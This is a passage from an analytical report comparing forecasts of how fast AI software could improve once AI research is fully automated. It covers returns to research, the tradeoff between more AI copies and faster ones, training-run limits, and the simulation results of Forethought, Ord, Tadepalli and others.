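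Greenblatt partly agrees, because people need time to get started on a project and so may get more than fifty times as much done in a year as in a week. To compensate, he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computing. Fifty years might also be worth more than fifty times one year for the same reason, but he expects the difference between a week and a year to matter more.

### Whether small experiments are enough

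If AutomatedCorp runs short of chips, it could replace large experiments with small ones. Several commenters doubted that this would work. One asked whether developers could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely write coherent text. A model that small may not be able to learn to reason, in which case any number of experiments on it would have shown nothing. Another commenter, who had no inside knowledge, guessed that before companies rely on a new training method, they test it on models at least about a hundredth of the final size.

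One commenter replied that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models. It might use a thousandth of the computing it could otherwise use for its final training run, and run many experiments near that size. This would set it back by the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms at the normal pace. If AutomatedCorp did improve its algorithms twenty times as fast, it could make that up in less than three months. But this works only if experiments at the smaller size are enough to sustain that pace.

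The field's history gives some support to both sides. Researchers have published many ideas that helped small models and failed on large ones. But AI companies still use the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, although its inventors tested it on models that were tiny by current standards. Hardly anyone believes that progress made so far will be useless for the larger models of the future, as it would be if nothing learned at small scale carried over.

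### What AI researchers expected

Forethought gave the five researchers it interviewed a less extreme scenario, in which a company has thirty copies of each employee, all thinking thirty times as fast. The copies would come with their own chips, and the company's other computing power would keep growing at its usual rate. Forethought asked how long the company would then need to make several years' worth of normal progress.

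| Researcher | Normal time and time with AI copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

These are small speed-ups for 900 times the labour. The researchers also disagreed about how the effect would change over time. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress that would soon slow, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to be larger over longer periods. One interviewee thought that once the easy improvements had been made, further work on algorithms would bring diminishing returns without more computing power. Another expected a new approach as important as the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would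 help people find it much sooner.

The researchers disagreed even more about where the gains would come from. Researcher 1 thought running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it would speed it up tenfold. For better allocation of staff and chips, estimates ranged from a 5% improvement in the whole project to something between tenfold and a hundredfold. One researcher said choosing experiments almost perfectly wouldn't be much better than what competent people do already. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could make a large difference.

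One interviewee worried that large numbers of AI researchers would "just create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code. He and his colleagues later found that human reviewers had twice as many pull requests to review. Their company mostly solved the problem by having AI do the reviews, which a fully automated company could do from the start.

### Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up

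Davidson and Houlden used the same scenario in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) to estimate how much faster AI software would improve immediately after full automation, with the stock of chips held fixed. Their median estimate is 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. They attribute about half of recent AI progress to better software and the rest to more computing power. So with no new chips, software progress at eight times its usual pace would equal about four years of ordinary AI progress in one year.

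They arrived at this range by judgement, after comparing several methods.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking the five interviewees for the overall effect | 10 |
| Combining the interviewees' estimates of separate gains | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much a lack of computing power would slow them down | 21 |
| Adding up specific gains from an AI as good as the best human programmers | 5 |
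| The same for an AI better than the best human researchers | 417 |
| A simple economic model | 15 |

The interviewees' direct answers averaged five (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers), and Davidson and Houlden doubled this because the interviewees were estimating overall progress rather than software progress. Asking about each gain separately produced estimates nearly three times as high. Some of these gains may overlap. For example, an experiment that fails because of a bug may also be one that nobody should have run, and a researcher can save the resources it uses only once.

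The next three rows come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and its supporting research. Its forecasters asked AI researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of the computing power, and the answer was about 40%. In a simple model, that implies an exponent of about 0.78 for labour, compared with 0.6 from Greenblatt's guess. Raising labour a hundredfold would speed up progress about 36-fold with an exponent of 0.78 and 16-fold with 0.6.

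The economic model in the last row treats number and speed differently, as the film argument suggests it should. Forethought gives labour an exponent of 0.5 and puts λ at 0.6:

speed-up = (30^0.6 · 30)^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

Having thirty times as many researchers contributes a factor of 2.8 to the initial speed-up, and making them thirty times as fast contributes a further factor of 5.5. The same model would give a speed-up of 7.7 with 900 copies of each employee at human speed, and 30 with a single copy at 900 times human speed. A forecaster who knew only that AI had multiplied the amount of thought by 900 could therefore be wrong about the initial speed-up by a factor of four, even if every other assumption was correct.

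Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of these results because less capable AI systems will probably have sped up research before full automation. Those systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements, leaving harder problems for fully automated researchers. The range of estimates is still very wide, and at its lower end, full automation would have about the effect that Anthropic looked for in 2026 and didn't find. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on other quantities, mainly the returns to research.

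### A century of science in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort would have to grow for science and technology as a whole to advance as far in ten years as they would in a century at the recent pace.

They take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues, who offer these values as an alternative to λ = 1 and β = 3.1. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the long-run formula gives technological growth of 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires ten times that rate, or 12.5% a year. To reach this rate immediately, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty of research. After ten years, it is about 620 times its original size.

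AI research effort could grow far more than this. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, training runs have stopped growing because of limits on electricity, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining improvement in software. More efficient models and more chips to run them on still increase AI research effort fivefold each year. A decade after AI contributes as much research as people do, its research effort is about ten million times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this growth would bring more than three hundred years of progress.

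MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation treats AI labour as extra researchers. If laboratories used some of their computing power to make AI researchers faster, they would need a smaller increase in total thought for the same progress. Speeding up all research tenfold would have the same immediate effect as the 21.5-fold increase in the number of researchers. By the end of the decade, having 620 times as many researchers would have the same effect as making research about 124 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this conversion in a footnote, equating a hundredfold increase in research effort with research that is about thirty times as fast.

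They also give a reason why λ may be higher for AI. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that about half of what looks like duplicated work is really a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, which wouldn't happen with copies of an AI system. If that raised λ halfway from 0.75 to 1, the initial jump would have to be about 14-fold instead of 21.5-fold.

The calculation assumes that AI thought can replace everything human researchers do, including their experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but still expect a century of progress in a decade. They argue partly that overall progress is an average across fields, so very fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in particle physics. Researchers could also reanalyse old data, and societies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

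Benjamin Jones's model, in which the slowest tasks hold everything back, need not contradict this, because it concerns tasks within research rather than whole fields. A cure for a disease needs a clinical trial as well as an idea, and no amount of mathematics can replace the trial. Progress across fields can be averaged only to the extent that people want progress in general. Someone waiting for better medicine would not see a century of medical progress in ten years just because computer science had advanced by two centuries.

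A more serious problem is that the calculation applies λ = 0.75 to a ten-million-fold increase in research effort. At that exponent, progress would at first be about 180,000 times as fast if the whole increase came at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with an alternative in which growth rises with the logarithm of research effort. Each doubling of the number of researchers then adds the same number of percentage points to the growth rate, because the work that is easiest to divide up gets done first.

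They set the alternative formula to match an exponent of 0.75 at today's level of effort and growth of 1.5% a year. With ten million times the effort, growth would rise to 19.6%, still enough for a century of progress in a decade. But the formula leaves out the increasing difficulty of research, and they accept that the case is no longer clear when this is included. Under this formula, ten million times as many researchers would raise growth no more than making all of today's research about thirteen times as fast.

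## Whether the acceleration sustains itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research effort keeps growing. In AI research, progress can supply the extra effort. Software that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory get twice as much AI work from the same chips, and that work can go into improving the software again. If this loop keeps accelerating progress without new chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. If each improvement takes more effort than the last one added, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows.

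Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on λ, on β, and on whether the laboratory uses its gains to run more copies of its AI researchers or to run them faster. Most forecasts leave out this last factor.

### Gains taken as extra copies

Forethought explains the loop with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The laboratory starts with one researcher, and the first two papers double its software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows in this case even though the workforce keeps doubling, because the number of papers required triples each time.

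If the number of papers needed instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months. An infinite series of these doublings would take eight months in total, by which time the software would be infinitely good. Physical limits would prevent that, but progress might follow the series for many doublings first.

To put this in terms of the growth equation, let A be the amount of thought a laboratory gets from each chip. (This choice also fixes the units of β, which would otherwise depend on how we measured the software.) If every gain goes into more copies, their number is proportional to A, and so:

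growth rate ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns to research, r, are above 1. Chan and colleagues derive the same condition in their supplement.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both his r and λ/β equal 1 when λ = β, but otherwise they usually differ. For example, when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 1.67 and Ord's r is 1.2. An estimate of one therefore can't be used in a formula that requires the other.

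A feedback loop that is slowing down can still produce fast progress for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before, and the fifth would take less than five days.

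### Gains taken as speed

In Forethought's example, the researchers never get in each other's way, so λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, two researchers write only 1.4 papers a month in total, and four write two. The second doubling, which requires three papers, then takes 2.1 months, and the third, which requires 4.5, takes 2.25 months, so the doublings slow down instead of speeding up. But if the laboratory kept one researcher and made it twice as fast each time, the same doublings would still take 1.5 and 1.1 months.

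The general condition takes only a line or two of algebra. It is original to this report, as are the figures calculated from it here and below. Suppose the number of researchers stays the same, their speed is proportional to A, and everything else in research speeds up with them, as in the film of a century of research. Speed has an exponent of 1, so:

growth rate ∝ A / A^β = A^(1 − β)

Progress now accelerates whenever β is below 1, whatever the value of λ. Since β equals λ/r, this means r must be above λ instead of above 1. With λ below 0.8, a laboratory with an r of 0.8 would see its progress slow down if it used its gains to run more copies of its AI researchers, but accelerate if it used them to run the researchers faster.

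A laboratory could also divide the gain. Let θ be the share that goes into speed, measured in logarithms. (This θ has nothing to do with the one that described how fast the ceiling on usable researchers rises.) Speed is then proportional to A^θ and the number of copies to A^(1−θ), which gives:

growth rate ∝ A^(θ + (1 − θ)λ − β)

The loop accelerates when θ is greater than (β − λ)/(1 − λ), which is 0.4 when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7. At that threshold, a laboratory whose software became ten times as efficient would run 4 times as many copies, each 2.5 times as fast. The table shows how much the split between more copies and faster copies matters with these exponents if the first doubling takes three months.

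| How the laboratory takes its gains | Growth rate after each doubling of software | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| All as copies | Falls 13% | 5 years |
| 40% as speed | Stays the same | 2.5 years |
| All as speed | Rises 23% | 14 months |

A laboratory may not be free to choose its θ. If it keeps the same model and uses the extra computing power to run each copy faster, the gain in speed is limited by κ, the cost of speed. At a κ of 1.8, roughly the value implied by what customers now pay for a fast setting, doubling efficiency yields only 47% more speed. The condition on β tightens from β < 1 to β < 1/κ, or 0.56, and the loop in the table dies out even if the laboratory puts everything into speed.

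Some improvements increase speed without this drawback. A model with a quarter as many weights runs about twice as fast and needs about a quarter of the computation per token. If better training makes such a model as good a researcher as the original, the same chips can run twice as many copies at twice the speed. That amounts to a θ of 0.5, just enough for the loop in the table to accelerate.

The only explicit guess at the division gives speed a smaller share. Davidson and Houlden's report for Forethought cites Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might give a laboratory a thousand times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. Leaving capability aside, speed accounts for about 0.17 of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

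Slow experiments reduce the benefit of speed here too. If a fixed stock of chips for experiments lowers the exponent on speed from 1 to 0.6, the loop accelerates only if β is below 0.6. Using the gains to run more copies instead would be worse still, because the same shortage lowers the exponent on the number of copies from 0.5 to 0.3.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

Ray Solomonoff's *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985) contains one of the oldest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. In Ord's retelling, computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, say every two years. Once AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the researchers become infinitely fast after four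 years.

Solomonoff assumed that each doubling takes the researchers two years by their own clock, which amounts to setting β to 0 in the growth equation, so the problems never get harder. With a β of 0.2, the value estimated from the history of chip density when λ was 1, the series would end only slightly later, after 4.7 years instead of 4. At 0.7 it would take nearly 11 years, and at 1 every doubling would take two years, so the series would never end. If Solomonoff had used the faster computers to run more researchers instead of faster ones, with β at 0 and λ at 0.5, the series would have lasted 6.8 years.

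The roboticist Hans Moravec found in 1999 and 2003 that speeds don't have to double for this to work. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times and the fourth four times, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. The total time grows without limit, reaching 15 years after a thousand generations and 29 years after a million. But if speeds rise with the square of the generation number (4, 9, 16 and so on), infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. Moravec placed the boundary between the two cases just above a straight-line increase in speed.

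However, denser chips are not necessarily faster. The clock speeds of ordinary processors largely levelled off in the 2000s, and much of the improvement since then has come from doing more calculations at once. This mostly gives a laboratory more AI researchers rather than faster ones. New chips also need new factories, and Ord points out that keeping Moore's Law going has taken ever more money as well as more researchers.

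### Generation time

Solomonoff's series reaches infinity because each turn of the loop takes less time than the one before. Ord shows that progress in separate steps can't reach infinity any other way. He calls the length of each turn the generation time. If it never falls below a week, there can be at most about 52 generations in a year. Each improves the software by a finite amount, so the software can't become infinitely good by any particular date, however large the improvements are.

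This is hard to see in the usual growth equation because the equation is continuous, so every improvement feeds back into research immediately. If the rate of progress is proportional to A², A becomes infinite in finite time. Under the same rule in a stepwise version with a fixed generation time, A grows much faster than exponentially but remains finite at every step.

Ord's theorem sets two conditions for A to reach infinity in finite time. The generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and the improvements must have an infinite sum. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of his examples, each turn of the loop multiplies A by 2^A, but A doesn't reach infinity in finite time because the generation time falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the generation number. In the other, each turn adds only 1/n to A, but A does reach infinity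 in finite time because the generation time falls in proportion to 1/n^1.01.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and the result is more useful as a guide to what happens when generation times stop falling. If each turn improves software by a constant factor, he expects growth to start at the rate human researchers can sustain, speed up while AI shortens the generation time, and then settle at a faster but steady exponential rate once the generation time can't fall further. He expects growth to level off finally as the software approaches its limits.

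Steady growth at that point could still be very fast. If the shortest possible generation took a month and each one doubled the efficiency of the software, a year would bring a 4,000-fold improvement. The theorem is therefore little help in judging whether an explosion would be dangerous. It does mean that a rising growth rate isn't proof that a quantity will become infinite by some date. A measure of AI that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would still be finite on every future date.

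Faster copies have an advantage that doesn't depend on λ, because they can shorten a generation more than extra copies can. Extra copies help only until the steps that must be done in sequence determine the generation's length, while faster copies can shorten those steps too. This advantage is limited because a generation usually includes things other than thinking.

### Training runs and chip factories

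The loops by which AI might improve AI take very different lengths of time. Ord estimates that replacing the method that prints the most advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's main training takes months, and improving a scaffold, the program that gives a model instructions and tools, takes seconds. The fastest loops are also the least powerful. An AI system that repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold would probably find some improvements and then stop finding them, because the model inside would stay the same.

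The most important feedback loop for software depends on training models. A laboratory can't see all the effects of a new training method until it has trained a model with it, and training a leading model takes three months or more. With a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory can finish training sooner only by using less computation or using it more efficiently.

Forethought thinks this would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one. A laboratory partly chooses how long its training runs last, and when progress is fast, it has more reason to finish before its new model is out of date. It can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. In Forethought's example, a laboratory's training runs take two months, and training then becomes 30 times as efficient. The laboratory could cut its runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model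 larger.

If the laboratory repeated this, its training runs would take 60 days, 20 days, 7 days and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into three months. That would satisfy Ord's condition on generation time. But the laboratory would be using about a third of each gain (in logarithms) to shorten training, leaving less for increasing its AI labour, so r would have to be above about 1.5 for progress to accelerate.

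A smaller share works better. Suppose each doubling of software needs one training run, and research and training both take three months at first. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the laboratory does best by putting about 13% of each gain into faster training, so that training times fall as fast as research times. Each doubling then takes 9% less time than the last, and the whole series takes 34 months. Without retraining, each would take 13% less time than the last, and the series would take 23 months. A workable share exists whenever λ is greater than β, which supports Forethought's view that retraining causes delay. Davidson and Houlden also simulated putting some software progress into shorter training runs, and their main conclusions didn't change.

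All of this holds only while training can keep getting shorter. Some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so each run must take some minimum time. Forethought answers that developers may rely more on methods that avoid long runs. Ord expects every such loop to reach a minimum eventually. These views are compatible if the minimum is days or hours, because a great deal could happen before training runs became that short.

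Feedback loops that include making chips are harder to shorten. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because researchers can use better software almost at once, while better hardware typically has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Forecasters ask whether r is above 1. Forethought's first report on the subject, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Its central estimates of r are 1.4 for computer vision (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. A rougher calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4, because the median kind of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%.

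Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because most of these figures leave out gains in capability and improvements made after the main training. But some of the progress in these figures may be due to the growing computing power researchers had during the period, so they lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. They conclude that an explosion is at least decently likely. The range supports little more than that, because it includes values both below and above 1.

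They assume that efficiency gains go into running more copies. They treat faster thinking as one of several improvements that together might raise r by up to a factor of two. Under the equation, using every gain for speed instead has the same effect on the threshold as dividing r by λ, which would double r if λ were 0.5.

The adjustment for growing computing power might need to be much larger. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Tadepalli cites, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as computing power grows contributed a factor of 2,700, while those that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could count on only the second kind, r would be far below 1. That is probably too pessimistic, since such a laboratory would already be working at a very large scale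 and could look for improvements suited to that scale.

### From returns to a timetable

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation, using central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The average exponents in that work are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The calculation starts from the current pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the previous one, and progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

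This calculation counts AI labour as extra researchers and uses a λ of 1.40. That value is hard to accept because it would mean that ten researchers achieve more than one who is ten times as fast, which the argument from taking turns makes unlikely. Historical data constrain the ratio of the exponents much more tightly than either exponent alone. The same estimate of r therefore also fits a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.36, which would give a quite different timetable.

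| Exponents | Gains taken as | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Copies | 76% | 17 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.36 | Copies | 91% | 44 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.36 | Speed | 64% | 11 months |

All three rows have the same r, about 1.4, so judging by r alone, we would expect an explosion in each case. But the time society has to prepare ranges from less than one year to nearly four. The last row is the least realistic because it requires experiments and training to speed up along with the researchers.

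### Simulations with limits

Chan and colleagues' calculation sets no limit on how efficient software can become, but Davidson and Houlden's simulations for Forethought do. Davidson and Houlden draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and combine it with the initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times. They guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limit. A gain of about 10,000 times would make training as efficient as human learning, and the rest would have to come from better data and learning methods than people have. In the model, r falls steadily with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit.

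| Amount of overall AI progress | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

With every parameter at a middle value, the loop itself adds little to the initial speed-up. Software initially improves eight times as fast as it does now, doubling about every 11 days. Progress accelerates for only about two and a half months and peaks at roughly 14% above its starting pace. By then r has dropped below 1, and progress slows for the rest of the year. Software doubles about 23 times over the year, which is equivalent to just under three years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. At a constant eightfold pace, it would have doubled 32 times. The loop produces a decade of progress in a year only when r is high and the limits are far away.

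Davidson and Houlden treat the number of AI researchers and their speed separately when they estimate the initial speed-up, but not afterwards. In their simulation, AI labour grows in proportion to the software, and the simulation applies the discount for parallel work to all of that labour, as if every gain went into running more copies rather than faster ones.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and then the AI Futures Model in 2026, relied less on r in its 2025 forecast and more on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. The forecast's result is near the fast end of the range from Davidson and Houlden, who give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*. Tadepalli puts the forecast among the models that measure research as a single quantity of effort, so its feedback loop doesn't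 distinguish between faster researchers and more researchers either.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to the whole economy. Advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The small figure for other sectors suggests that r in software might not have to be above 1 if advances elsewhere make up the difference.

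Davidson and colleagues calculate AI labour by multiplying available computing power by software efficiency. Doubling efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling computing power, and speed has no separate role. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as a lower limit on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

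### Before full automation

The models so far start with AI that can do all the research. Tadepalli asks whether the loop can sustain itself while people still do some of the research. In his model, this requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

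If only efficiency improves, AI produces more and more work on its own tasks, but the people doing the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and both must be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07, barely enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. A 6% reduction would bring the ratio down to the threshold.

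Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. He combines the horizon's growth with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, and finds that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After he removes the growth that came from extra computing power, the return on capability is 3.45, well above 1.

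These are central estimates, and the data behind them are poor. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it was in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

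The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out AI researchers who are better than any person at choosing what to study, and including them would make an explosion more likely. It measures AI labour in units of ordinary researchers, so a copy that becomes twice as fast counts the same as two copies.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI could keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues report the paper's findings that AI's productivity gains had not reached that point by July 2026, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. According to Tadepalli, this approach relies on measuring how strongly progress responds to its inputs overall, rather than deriving the response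 from individual tasks. Measuring the response to better AI this way would capture the combined effect of faster copies and more copies, but would not show how much each contributed.

### How speed would change the odds

None of the models that start from full automation has a separate exponent for speed in its feedback loop. We can estimate how much that matters using Davidson and Houlden's range for r. They spread their probability evenly on a log scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which implies a 58% chance that progress accelerates. With their λ of 0.6, the r needed for acceleration falls as more of the gains come from speed.

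| Share of gains taken as speed | r must be above | Chance that progress accelerates at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 58% |
| 0.17, as in Greenblatt's guess | 0.90 | 63% |
| 0.5, as with smaller models of equal ability | 0.75 | 71% |
| All | 0.60 | 82% |

These probabilities already account for a fixed stock of chips for experiments, because that limit reduces the effects of researchers' speed and number by the same proportion. They don't account for the extra computing power that speed often requires, and few laboratories could come close to the last row. With Greenblatt's division, speed adds only about five percentage points to the probability, much less than the uncertainty about r.

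The advantage would also be temporary. Chips limit how fast a model can run, and once its copies reach that limit, the laboratory can use further gains only to run more copies. From then on, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.
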